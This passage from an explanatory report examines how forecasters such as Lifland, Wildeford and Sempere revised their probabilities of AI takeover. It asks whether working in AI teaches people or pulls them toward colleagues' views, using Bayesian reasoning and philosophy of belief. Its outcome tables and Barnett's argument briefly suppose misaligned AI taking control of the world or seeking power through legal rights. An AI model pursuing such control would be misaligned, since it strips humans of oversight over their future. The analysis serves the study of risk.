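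Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI with a demanding version of the Turing test. Judges try to tell a machine from humans who are more knowledgeable than 95% of the population, can consult experts, and try to prove that they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the real humans. The team asked its forecasters to follow the spirit of this definition rather than the letter.

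Eight people submitted forecasts, and this time the team published each person's numbers. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 44% to 75%.

The post calls the September estimates of the chance of AGI, 32% by late 2042 and 73% by 2100, "a bit lower" than the new ones. But the change was large for the nearer date. By January, six of the eight forecasters thought AGI had at least an even chance of arriving by 2039.

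The September survey had used a different definition, based on AI transforming the economy as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would. The new definition may explain some of the change, but it could also have pushed the estimates the other way. The team noted that AI might become very valuable long before it could pass the test, in which case the new milestone would come later than the old one.

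The team attributed the change partly to having more time to think, including about whether the arguments they came across were a biased sample. Members had also spent a lot of time using the newest AI systems and had seen others build applications on them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and Microsoft was discussing investing billions more in the company.

As a group, the forecasters also now relied more on thinking through how AI might progress year by year and what might slow it down, such as a war over Taiwan. Some still gave substantial weight to methods such as Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far. If each year since the field began in 1956 counts as one failed attempt, the rule gives about a 23% chance of AGI in the 20 years from 2022.

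The forecasters seem to have learned about timelines by spending time with new systems, which gave them evidence they hadn't had in September. It is harder to tell whether their change of method also reflects learning. It may have been a sensible response to a technology with few useful precedents, or they may have absorbed the habits of people who specialise in AI forecasting. The post describes the change but gives no argument for it.

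The team warned that members who found AI important or interesting might have been more likely to take part. It also said that nearly the same people answered both times. Eight of the ten people it thanked in January had also forecast in September. Self-selection may have raised both sets of forecasts, but it is unlikely to explain much of the change between them.

### A different question in October 2024

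The January update gave no new estimate of takeover or existential catastrophe. In October 2024, the team considered a much narrower question about AI and other dangers. Seven forecasters estimated how likely each danger was to cause more than a million direct deaths in any one of the next ten years (Samotsvety, 2024). Six of them gave estimates for AI, which were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The geometric mean of the odds, this time without trimming, is 9.7%. The figures for war and natural pandemics were 23% and 22%.

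A million deaths is far short of an existential catastrophe, and the question looked only ten years ahead, so the forecasts were not an update of the 2022 risk estimates. The question also counted misuse, such as a biological weapon invented by AI. One forecaster put the chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arriving within the ten years at about 40%. The same forecaster put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. That total includes wars fought with AI. Another forecaster reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%.

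Only four of the seven had taken part in the 2022 survey, and the team put less work into the new one. A reply in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, calls the exercise "pretty casual" and says it is easy to imagine a version with 10 or 100 times the effort.

In February 2026, Samotsvety's list of its own posts showed no forecast on AI risk after the September 2022 survey. That survey therefore appears to be the group's only published estimate of AI takeover, and there is no public record of whether its members as a group have become more or less worried since.

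## Which other ranked forecasters moved into AI work, and which way did their estimates go?

After Lifland, the best documented case is Peter Wildeford, the forecaster who asked to see Samotsvety's numbers in 2022. His estimate of AI catastrophe appears to have risen from about 14% in July 2023 to between 20% and 30% in June 2025, though the two figures may not cover the same events. Nuño Sempere, a co-founder of Samotsvety, lowered his estimate. In January 2023 he put the chance of doom at around 10% and gave several reasons for the change.

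| Forecaster | Forecasting record | AI work | Risk estimate before AI became the main job | Risk estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 1st of all time on INFER, February 2024 | AI his main occupation by May 2023 | 35% for AI takeover this century (September 2022) | Not published |
| Peter Wildeford | Top 20 on Metaculus, undated | Oversaw AI research among other subjects by July 2023; head of policy at an AI advocacy group by April 2026 | 10% for AI takeover by 2100, or 14% including dictatorships that rely on AI (July 2023) | 20% to 30% for "p(doom)", no time limit (June 2025) |
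| Nuño Sempere | 2nd of all time on INFER, February 2024 | No job devoted to AI; later ran Sentinel, which monitors global catastrophes of all kinds | About 10% for "doom", no explicit time limit (January 2023) | Not applicable |

Daniel Kokotajlo came from AI forecasting and OpenAI, not from general contests, though people often list him with these forecasters. Misha Yagudin and Juan Cambeiro have strong contest records, but Samotsvety's averages don't show either one's individual view.

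### Peter Wildeford's move into AI policy

Wildeford worked as a data scientist for five years and co-founded Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises foundations and charities on subjects from insect welfare to AI, in 2018. He forecast in his spare time. In a 2022 interview, *Peter Wildeford on Forecasting*, the host of The Inside View said he was quickly becoming one of the top forecasters on Metaculus. Wildeford recalled that in December 2021 he had put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 55% to 60%.

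Wildeford now ranks in the top 20 there, according to *Peter Wildeford*, a profile by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In a review of his own 2023 forecasting contest, the blogger Scott Alexander tentatively included Wildeford among the few entrants whose results looked like more than luck. Epoch AI reported that Wildeford also came 14th of 421 in a 2025 survey on AI progress.

His move into AI was gradual. By the time of the 2022 interview, Rethink Priorities had switched its nuclear risk team to AI governance. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with readers in July 2023, Wildeford (2023) said that as co-chief executive he oversaw the group's work on AI, on other existential risks and on surveys. He called AI an urgent and large threat even compared with other existential risks. He also now thought that work on AI risk was short of money, which he had not thought a year earlier.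 The first three outside organisations he recommended to donors all worked on AI policy.

He then moved further into AI work. *Peter Wildeford on AI Policy*, a Center for AI Policy podcast episode, describes him as co-founder and chief advisory executive of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. By April 2026 he was head of policy at the AI Policy Network, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)* (2026). The network seeks bipartisan support for policies that prepare the United States for superintelligence.

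He had already worked on AI when he gave his July 2023 estimate, though AI was not yet his whole job, so the estimate only partly counts as a "before" figure.

### What Wildeford predicted in 2023

In that question-and-answer session, Wildeford estimated the chances of seven possible states of the world at the end of 2100, with the probabilities adding up to 100%.

| State of the world at the end of 2100 | Probability |
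|---|---|
| Broadly similar to 2023, in the way that 2023 was broadly similar to 1946 | 73% |
| A misaligned AI controls the world, but humans are not extinct | 9% |
| Life is good for humans, but there is some other moral disaster, such as widespread abuse of digital minds | 6% |
| People have aligned AI and a really great future | 5% |
| A dictatorship controls the world after someone deliberately misused AI | 4% |
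| A misaligned AI has caused human extinction | 1% |
| Humans are extinct for another reason, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or a different AI scenario | 2% |

The second and sixth rows add up to a 10% chance of AI takeover. Adding the dictatorship gives 14% for existential catastrophe from AI. The total could be as high as 22% if the moral disasters and all the other extinctions also count, but he didn't say how much of the 2% for those extinctions came from AI.

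Wildeford expected people to survive most AI takeovers. One reader asked whether, in those cases, the AI would take decades to kill everyone or would share enough human values to keep people around. The distinction between takeover and extinction matters when comparing estimates, because his would have been between 1% and 3% in a survey only about extinction and 10% in one about takeover.

Wildeford also forecast when AI would be able to cause an existential catastrophe on its own. He disliked the term "AGI" because he couldn't tell what would count as reaching it. His *Re existential security, what are your AGI timelines* (2023) gives a 5% chance of AI with this capability arriving before 2035, 20% before 2041, 50% before 2054 and 80% before 2400. These figures allow for regulation, wars and other disasters that might delay or prevent such AI.

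He gave AI capable of ending civilisation a 50% chance of arriving before 2054, but gave all the drastic outcomes combined only a 27% chance by 2100. Together, these forecasts imply at least a 23% chance that in 2100 such AI will have existed for nearly half a century and life will still look broadly familiar. Much of his optimism in 2023 came from what he expected after such systems arrived, and only part from doubt that they would arrive.

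He also thought that if AI of this kind arrived by the end of 2070, there was a 28% chance it would lead to an existential catastrophe within the following hundred years. He put the probability of its arrival by 2070 at between 50% and 80%, which implies an overall risk of between 14% and 22%. That matches the range from his seven outcomes, which suggests that he had thought about how the numbers fitted together, even though he called them very tentative.

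### Did Wildeford's estimate rise?

He next gave a figure in June 2025, in comments on *My p(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He put his p(doom) at 20% to 30% and the chance of literal extinction at less than 5%. When a reader was surprised by the gap, he explained that "doom" also covered humans permanently losing power over their future. He said this could happen through a stable dictatorship or a gradual loss of influence to AI, and that people might even have nice lives afterwards.

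If the 14% from 2023 is the right comparison, his estimated odds of catastrophe rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 in two years, but there are two reasons to doubt this.

The first is that he gave no time limit in 2025. His 2023 figures stop at 2100, and a longer period would raise them. In 2023 he also gave 28% for the century after the AI's arrival, assuming it arrived by 2070, and that figure is already within the 2025 range.

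The second is that his 2025 definition mentions gradual disempowerment, which was not one of the seven outcomes in 2023. A world in which people had slowly handed control to AI but still lived comfortably might have counted as "broadly similar to 2023", as a moral disaster, or as neither. His 2023 total would have been 16% if he had counted a third of the moral disasters as doom, and 20% if he had counted all of them. His extinction estimates are easier to compare. They were 1% to 3% in 2023 and less than 5% in 2025, which is consistent with no change.

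His method is also loose enough to produce a change of this size. In the 2022 interview he estimated the chance of a nuclear attack on London, giving a war between Russia and NATO a 5% chance, nuclear escalation 40% and a strike on London 60%, which multiply to 1.2%. He then said the answer was probably nearer to a third or a fifth of one percent. He had cut his estimate by a factor of about four to six within a minute, without learning anything new. It is reasonable for a forecaster to check a quick calculation against his overall judgment, but this makes a shift from 14% to 20% or 30%, given in two informal comments two years apart, weak evidence that he changed his mind.

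Wildeford took part in a study of disagreements about AI risk in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. He guessed that the study's sceptics would give higher estimates if asked again, because AI had developed so much since then. He didn't say that this progress had raised his own estimate.

### Nuño Sempere's doubts

Sempere is the best example of a top forecaster who looked closely at AI without becoming very worried about it. He had discussed the subject with the same teammates as Lifland, but his *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* explains why estimates such as "80% doom by 2070" made him uneasy. Some of his reasons concern the community around AI risk and how its arguments spread, and the rest concern AI itself.

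One of these is about multi-step calculations like the one behind Lifland's 35%. Nate Soares had objected that this method is biased towards low answers. Sempere accepted that it might be, but thought the answers might also be low because a catastrophe really does require several separate things to go wrong. For example, an AI system that causes a large disaster still has to turn the disaster into human extinction. He suggested giving some weight to each explanation. If the steps gave 5% and a version corrected for bias gave 40%, someone who found the two explanations equally likely would end up at about 22%.

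Sempere also distrusted the concepts in the arguments. Many of the concepts he had absorbed came from a period when researchers imagined advanced AI as an ideal reasoning machine, or as a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that devised its own rules of thumb. Such a machine might well have alien values, seek to dominate the world and hide its plans until it could win. He wasn't sure which of these worries applied to systems built with deep learning, so he lowered his estimate somewhat.

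He agreed that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be a great danger. But he didn't think he could infer much from this about the next few decades, because the danger might appear first in weaker forms that people could deal with. He also thought AI could match the Industrial Revolution in importance and still change the world slowly enough for people to adapt, as they did to electricity and the internet. He thought surprises such as pandemics or wars would mostly delay AGI by disrupting supply chains.

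The argument about weaker forms of danger holds only if people notice those dangers and respond well. Lifland had also allowed for this, but still thought total disempowerment likely. The argument about old concepts was reasonable in January 2023, but Sempere wrote it before GPT-4, and later systems provide much more evidence for testing it.

He warned that the essay tried to put a feeling of unease into words, which can lead to rationalisation, and that it largely argued against views he had come across between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. He also wondered whether he had reasoned himself into a position where other people's arguments could no longer change his mind.

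Sempere gave a 40% chance that building advanced power-seeking AI would become possible and affordable by 2070, and around a 10% chance of doom. If both figures have the same deadline, and doom requires such AI, he gave about a 25% chance of doom once the technology was feasible. Lifland's equivalent figure was 44%. Lifland's overall estimate of doom was 3.5 times Sempere's, because he thought the technology was twice as likely to become feasible and about 1.75 times as likely to lead to doom if it did. Part of the difference in feasibility comes from Lifland's later deadline of 2100.

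Six months after Sempere's essay, Wildeford, who later headed an AI policy team, gave a 28% chance of existential catastrophe if dangerous AI arrived by 2070. Their definitions differed, but this was surprisingly close to the estimate Sempere, a self-described sceptic, gave on roughly the same question, with only about three points between them. They disagreed more about how soon the technology would arrive, since Wildeford gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070.

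Sempere was sceptical only in a narrow sense, since his own 10% is still far above the median superforecaster's estimate. He rejected near-certainty of disaster, and thought a 70% or 80% chance of AI catastrophe within our lifetimes was probably wrong. He thought the difference between those estimates and his own mattered little in practice, though it made him somewhat more interested in measures such as bunkers, which would help against many kinds of disaster.

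The essay describes a downward change without giving its starting point. Lifland's 2022 essays have the same gap in the other direction.

### The founders of Mechanize

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett were involved with Metaculus and Epoch AI before 2025, when they founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Erdil and Barnett have publicly argued against views common among people who worry about AI risk, but on different questions.

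Erdil disagrees with Lifland about timelines. Epoch AI describes Erdil as arguing that AGI is several decades away, and contrasts him with Lifland, whose median was then around 2031. They disagree about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AI that can do every job. They could therefore predict the same test results for next year and still expect AGI to arrive decades apart. Strong benchmark results also give Lifland more reason than Erdil to bring his date closer.

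Barnett disagrees about how dangerous AI will be. He expects it to become smarter than people, but thinks it unlikely that any single system will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects misaligned systems to seek legal rights instead, then take jobs, own property and trade with people, because working within existing institutions would serve their goals better than a war. He compares them with genetically engineered humans, who might be smarter than everyone else without trying to seize power.

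He also thinks alignment will probably be fairly easy. GPT-4 appeared to understand and follow human morality, and he found it more plausible that this was real than that the system was hiding other motives. He argues that since checking an action is usually easier than coming up with it, people should be able to supervise a system slightly smarter than themselves, then use that system to help supervise the next one, and so on. A critic replied that when researchers had tried a chain of this kind, it helped on chess puzzles but not on judging which chatbot answers people would prefer. This is evidence against relying on the chain as it stands, though a better version might still work.

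Barnett's most unusual argument is about values. He expects misaligned AI systems to be conscious and to share many human concepts, so he sees no strong moral reason to prefer a future under human control to one that these systems partly control. People who disagree about this can give different risk estimates even if they agree completely about what AI will do. For example, someone who accepted Lifland's first five steps but put the last one (that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe) at 20% instead of 95% would end up at about 7% instead of 35%.

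Neither Barnett nor Erdil has a row in the table, because Barnett hasn't turned these arguments into a risk estimate and Erdil's position is about dates. Barnett's case is still relevant to the question of absorption, because it shows that long contact with a worried community evidently doesn't make everyone in it worried. He considers himself an effective altruist and has known the movement for about a decade, yet he disagrees with most of its members about whether to slow AI down. After he co-founded his company, a prominent member publicly called him a "sellout and traitor".

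### A sceptical timeline from inside OpenAI

Ted Sanders, a forecaster who worked at OpenAI, also thought AI was unlikely to transform the world soon. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), he and Ari Allyn-Feuer estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all human work at or below the cost of human labour. They listed ten conditions for this and, like Carlsmith, multiplied the conditional probabilities. The least likely condition, at 16%, was that running such a system would cost less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work. Others included cheap, capable robots and no war or regulation that derailed progress.

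The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%. If each had been 75%, their product would have been nearly 6%, fourteen times as high. Moderate changes to the probabilities therefore change the result greatly, as in Lifland's calculation, and the effect is stronger with ten steps.

This is a timeline estimate with a demanding definition and an early deadline, so it can't be compared with Wildeford's 20% to 30% or Sempere's 10%. AI could also cause a catastrophe without first becoming cheap enough to do almost every job.

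### Direction and employer

No forecaster in the table has risk estimates for the same event and date from both before and after starting AI work, so none has a clearly measured rise or fall. Wildeford comes closest, with one apparent rise that different definitions could explain. Lifland only has an estimate from before any AI work. Sempere reported a fall but never took a job devoted to AI.

The forecasters' opinions seem to match the kind of organisation they joined. Lifland and Wildeford, who give the highest risk estimates, went to groups that study AI risk or press for policies to reduce it. Erdil, Barnett and Sanders, who doubt either that AI will advance quickly or that it is dangerous, worked at companies that build or apply AI. The forecasters may have chosen organisations that already shared their views, or they may have adopted their colleagues' views after joining.

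Five people are too few to establish a pattern, particularly since two of them are included for their timelines rather than their estimates of catastrophe. Lifland's is the only case where the dates are clear enough to suggest that the opinion came before the job. For the others, the public estimates start too late or measure the wrong thing, so they don't show which came first.

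## What would distinguish learning from absorption?

A forecaster whose risk estimate rises after she takes a job in AI may have learned something, or she may have absorbed her colleagues' views. In both cases she can give sincere reasons for the higher number. To tell the cases apart, an outsider can look at how large the change was, whether she should have expected it, and how it compares with changes among similar forecasters who took no such job. Another question, a philosophical one, is whether she should trust a belief that depends on who her colleagues are.

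### How much evidence would justify the rise?

Suppose she goes from 5% to 35% on AI takeover by 2100. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 35% is odds of 7 to 13, so her odds have risen by a factor of (7/13) ÷ (1/19), or about 10. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

So what she learned has to be about ten times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't. For example, she might expect to see it in 60% of the futures that lead to a takeover and 6% of those that don't.

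A lot of evidence is far weaker than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example about the war in Ukraine. Suppose there is an even chance that every new type of Western weapon carries a 2% risk of provoking Vladimir Putin into a nuclear strike, and an even chance that none of them do. After three new weapons and no strike, the probability that the weapons carry this risk has only fallen from 50% to 48.5%. It would take about 115 weapons without a strike to change the odds tenfold. A year without an AI disaster is similarly weak evidence, because most people who expect a takeover this century also expected a quiet year.

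Smaller pieces of evidence can add up. Three that each double the odds multiply them by 8 if they are independent. But a forecaster who hears one argument from three colleagues may count it as three pieces of evidence.

News that AI is advancing quickly usually can't produce a rise this large by itself. If a takeover requires very capable AI, and she becomes certain that such AI will arrive by 2100, her new estimate is her old one divided by the probability she previously gave to its arrival. To go from 5% to 35% this way, she must have given its arrival only a one-in-seven chance. If she had given it 80%, as Lifland did in 2022, becoming certain would only raise her estimate from 5% to just over 6%. The rest of the rise would have to come from a new view of how dangerous the technology is, so an outsider should ask what evidence she has about the danger.

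Arguments can also move an estimate a long way without any new data. In a six-step calculation like Lifland's, a forecaster who heard one good argument about each step could raise each probability from 61% to 84%, which would take her total from about 5% to 35%. She would have learned something, but she also wouldn't have thought much about her first estimate. A large rise therefore doesn't prove absorption, but the forecaster should be able to point to strong evidence or to a mistake in her earlier reasoning.

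### Could she have seen it coming?

A coherent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she could raise it now. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence.

Suppose she is at 5% and plans a year of study that she expects to leave her at either 35% or 1%. If q is the probability that she ends at 35%, then

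5 = 35q + 1(1 − q)

which gives q = 4/34, or about 12%. She has to think it 88% likely that a year of study will leave her less worried than before. If she thinks the two results equally likely, her estimate should already be 18%.

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose six steps Lifland borrowed, derives a limit from the same principle in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Nobody should think their estimate has more than a 1 in x chance of growing x times. If the chance were higher, the average of the possible later estimates would exceed the present one even if all the other possible estimates were zero. A rise from 5% to 35% is sevenfold, so she can't give it more than a 14% chance. He applies the limit to sceptics in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*. Someone whose estimate is one in a million can't think there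 is more than a one in a thousand chance of it ever reaching one in a thousand.

The principle allows people to predict the direction of a change. Carlsmith gives an example, suggested by the researcher Katja Grace, of someone in a boat who is 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8%. She is 80% sure there will be no sign, in which case her estimate will rise to 10%. But there is a 20% chance that she will see the sign and her estimate will drop to zero, so the average of her possible estimates, weighted by their probability, is still 8%.

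Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive, and will probably be safe, is in a similar position. She should expect to grow only slightly more worried as it approaches. For example, Carlsmith's original 5% estimate included a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by 2070. If he had become certain that they would exist and changed nothing else, his estimate would have risen to 7.7%.

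He thinks in most other cases people should expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe. A forecaster at 5% thinks catastrophe is unlikely, so she should usually expect to become less worried over time. If she keeps becoming more worried, she should ask whether her starting estimate was too low.

### What if nearly everyone rises?

Now suppose that five forecasters all start at 5%, each expects to end at either 35% or 1%, and all five end at 35%. If each had studied independent evidence, the chance of this would be about 1 in 44,000, so it would be much more reasonable to conclude that their starting estimates were too low.

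But if all five had reacted to the same piece of news, the chance would be 12%, the same as for one person. The principle requires each forecaster to balance possible rises against possible falls across all the ways the news might turn out. The news then turns out only one way, which is the same for everybody. A hundred coherent forecasters could all raise their estimates after the release of one surprising AI system, and together those changes would be little more informative than a single forecaster's.

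If the group's estimates keep rising, news they all saw becomes a weaker explanation, because each new development could also have lowered the estimates. Under Carlsmith's limit, a coherent forecaster can give at most a 1 in 8 chance to her estimate growing eightfold, whether in one jump or three doublings.

Many estimates may also have fallen without the public hearing about it. If a hundred forecasters each studied the subject for a year, about 12 might end at 35% and 88 at 1%. If the 12 then took jobs in AI risk and wrote about it, while the others went back to forecasting elections, the public would see 12 rises and no falls, even though all hundred had revised their estimates correctly. To interpret the public rises, an outsider would need to know how many people looked into the subject and lost interest.

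### People who should have moved earlier

Carlsmith uses himself as an example of a starting estimate that was too low. He isn't sure that any new evidence justified more than doubling his 5% estimate of catastrophe so soon after he published it. Together with his 65% estimate that the relevant AI systems would be built, the 5% implied that he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine if they were. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than that.

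He thinks the problem was that he didn't believe at a gut level what he had concluded through explicit reasoning. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but he was still surprised when he used the newest ones. When he opened a paper in April 2023 about 25 AI characters living in a small simulated town, he felt more inclined to think he was living in a simulation himself, even though a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he would see something like it.

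He uses a bet to show how this mistake can lose money. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of AI doom if GPT-6 turns out to be frighteningly smart. She expects that a ticket paying $100 if doom happens would then be worth $20, so she agrees to sell one for $30 in that case. GPT-6 arrives and frightens her, and her estimate jumps to 50%. She now has to accept $30 for a ticket she values at $50. If she could have predicted her reaction, she should have used the higher estimate from the start.

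Carlsmith advises people who notice a mistake like this to correct it at once rather than hold their estimate down to stay consistent. This is good advice, but it makes the direction test less conclusive. A forecaster whose estimate jumps after she joins a worried group can also say that she was wrong before, and she may be right. Carlsmith's own correction could also reflect social influence, since he had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, where many people took AI risk seriously.

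People should also trust their future judgment before they adopt their expected future estimate now. A person with a fear of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, and Carlsmith agrees that she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Before taking a job in AI, a forecaster at 5% could say what estimate she expects to hold after two years of the work, and whether she would trust it. She should raise her estimate now if she expects to be at 35% and to be right, but if she expects to reach 35% only because everyone around her would believe it, she is predicting her own absorption.

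### Comparing those who moved with those who stayed

An ideal study would recruit skilled forecasters willing to work on AI and decide by lottery which of them got AI jobs. Everyone would give estimates for the same events and dates before the lottery and for several years after. The lottery would make the groups alike on average at the start, so selection couldn't explain a later difference between them.

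The lottery still wouldn't separate learning from absorption, because a new job brings new evidence and new colleagues together. Separating them would take a third group, paid to study the same material for the same amount of time, but alone. Comparing this group with the people who neither studied nor took the jobs would measure the effect of study, and comparing it with the people who took the jobs would measure the effect of colleagues, along with any evidence that only insiders can see. The researchers could also use the lottery to choose employers. If some forecasters went to an AI company and others to a group that campaigns against the risks, and their estimates diverged even though they saw the same evidence, their colleagues would be the likely reason.

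Few forecasters would agree to be randomly assigned to a career, so the nearest realistic substitute is to compare how estimates of AI catastrophe changed among those who moved into AI work and among similar forecasters who did not. This removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups, including any greater worry that those who moved had all along, and of any news that shifted everyone's estimates equally.

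For example, suppose the forecasters who moved went from 10% to 25% while those who stayed went from 5% to 10%. In percentage points, the rises are 15 and 5, so two thirds of the larger rise seems related to the job. In odds, the estimate tripled for those who moved and slightly more than doubled for those who stayed. The job then accounts for an extra factor of only about 1.4, or about a third of the rise on a logarithmic scale. Odds are the better measure because a piece of evidence with a given likelihood ratio multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, whatever their starting estimate.

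The comparison assumes that without the job, both groups would have changed by the same factor. This could be false if people apply for AI jobs because their worry is already growing. A single estimate before the move wouldn't reveal that growth, but several over the preceding year or two might. Repeated estimates also help because people's views fluctuate. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for disaster strikes him as oddly specific. A forecaster who gave one estimate on a calm day before the move and another on a bad day after it could appear to have changed her mind when she hadn't.

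The forecasters discussed so far haven't published such a series, but forecasters who examined AI risk for a study, without joining the field, are a near match for the group that studied alone.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Learning | Absorption | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The estimate changes when she meets particular evidence or arguments, whether or not she has the job yet. | The estimate drifts towards her colleagues' after she joins, even in months with no important news. | The estimate is already high before she joins and changes little because of the job. |
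| Reasons given | She can name what changed her mind and explain why it would be less likely if the risk were low. | She gives the group's usual reasons, or cites people she respects, and can't say which reason moved her. | She gives much the same reasons as before she joined. |
| Spread of views | People who see the same evidence move in the same direction, even if they work for rival organisations. | Views converge within each organisation, but around different numbers. | Colleagues already resemble each other on the day they join. |
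| Later accuracy | She begins to beat equally skilled outsiders on AI questions that have resolved. | She gains no advantage, and her mistakes resemble her colleagues' mistakes. | Her accuracy doesn't change because of the job. |

Timing is the easiest of these to check. An estimate made before someone took the job, like Lifland's 35%, is easier to interpret than a rise afterward. A later rise looks more like learning if it follows news that also changed the estimates of forecasters outside the field.

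People are good at finding reasons for what they already believe, so their stated reasons count for less than their willingness to revise their estimates in both directions. Carlsmith remembers hearing someone say in 2018 that experimental results could make them more worried, but only arguments from first principles could make them less worried. Anyone who follows that policy will raise their estimate after bad results and never lower it after good ones, so the increases are weak evidence about AI. It would be more reassuring if a forecaster said in advance which result would lower her estimate, then lowered it when that result came.

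Good evidence and group pressure can both lead colleagues to agree, so their agreement alone doesn't show which was responsible. Comparing forecasters across employers helps, because people at AI companies, at policy groups and outside the field can all see the main public evidence about AI. If learning from that evidence explained the changes in their estimates, all three groups should have moved in roughly the same direction.

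Accuracy is the most objective test, but it can be measured only on questions that have resolved, such as those about benchmark scores, company revenues and the dates of new laws. Better forecasts on these would show that forecasters who moved into AI had learned something about AI progress. They could still be wrong about how dangerous AI is, and a change in that judgment usually has to account for most of a rise from 5% to 35% in their estimate of catastrophe.

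### Does it matter that she would have believed something else elsewhere?

If a forecaster who joined a group worried about AI had instead taken a job at an AI company, she would have heard other arguments and might now hold a different view. Philosophers disagree about whether learning that a belief may have depended on such a choice is a reason to doubt it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised the problem from his own experience. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction is between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Cohen concluded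 that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which disturbed him because studying there is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

Roger White doubts that facts like this can undermine a belief by themselves. He begins *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) with an ordinary case in which the cause of a belief is also a good reason for it. He thinks his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Similarly, a forecaster might worry about AI because of a report she read at work, and the report might be right.

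In *Irrelevant Influences*, Katia Vavova discusses the rest of White's case (Vavova, 2016). White argues that Cohen's discovery is troubling only because it reveals a disagreement among able people, and that how each side came to its view gives no further reason for doubt. He also denies that people need independent proof that their reasoning is reliable before they can trust it. Nobody could give such proof for all their beliefs at once, so requiring it would lead to doubting everything.

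Vavova agrees that the demand for proof is too strong, but she thinks the history of a belief can still matter. She calls an influence irrelevant if it affected what someone believes but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example is an imaginary experiment in which a participant reads data on pet therapy for elderly patients and finds it convincing. The researchers tell the participant that they showed half the group hidden images that made them misread the data, and that they can't say which half she was in. She can't argue that she must have been in the other half because pet therapy works and she believes it works, since that argument relies on the judgment she now has reason to doubt.

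Vavova concludes from cases like this that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error isn't enough, so this principle doesn't lead to doubting everything.

Under this principle, Cohen should have lost some confidence. He considered Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, yet their students reached opposite conclusions. One school must have been leading its students to the wrong conclusion, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. But he could have kept his view if he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was so charismatic that students tended to copy him, while Oxford's was dull.

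Cohen knew the arguments on both sides, but there may be some arguments a forecaster would have heard only in the other job. The arguments she did hear are relevant to the risk, but it is an accident that she heard those and not the others. She can correct for this by reading what people in the other job read and asking them what they find unconvincing in her view. If her estimate holds up, she has less reason to worry about where it came from.

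Suppose, though, that she knows both sets of arguments well and still thinks that with other colleagues she would have found the other side more convincing, which puts her in Cohen's position. White's account suggests that she should consider the fact that skilled forecasters disagree with her, and that her career gives her no further reason for doubt. Vavova's principle is more useful here because it specifies what she needs, which is a reason to trust her own workplace more that doesn't depend on her view of AI risk. A better record on resolved AI questions would count, and so would evidence that the other workplace punishes dissent. The fact that her colleagues take the danger seriously would not count, because it favors them only if she is right that the danger is real.

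Vavova doesn't say how far people in this position should revise, since it depends on the details. As a rough illustration, suppose the forecaster is at 35% and decides there is an even chance that her colleagues skewed her reading of the evidence. If she thinks an unskewed reading would have left her at 5%, her new estimate should be about 20%, halfway between the two.

She might answer that reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so even if she would have believed something else in a different job, that wouldn't make either belief irrational. Vavova replies that even if this is true, an influence can make people break their own standards. Ranked forecasters often start by asking how frequently similar things have happened. If one of them stopped doing this for AI only because nobody in her new office does it, she would have reason to distrust her new estimate,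 whatever the right method is.

The same reasoning applies to forecasters who stayed out of AI work. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5%, and whose friends all find the subject silly, might realise she would put it at 35% if she had taken a job in AI. If she has no independent reason to think her friends are better judges than the people she would have worked with, she should raise her estimate.

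## Do skilled forecasters change their estimates when they study AI risk without joining the field?

Researchers have asked superforecasters several times to spend weeks or months examining AI risk, and their estimates have generally changed little. In the most intensive project, a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters worked for a median of about 80 hours. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

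These forecasters are the closest we have to a comparison group for people like Lifland and Wildeford, but the match is imperfect, partly because researchers in one project chose forecasters for being sceptical.

### Four months of debate in 2022

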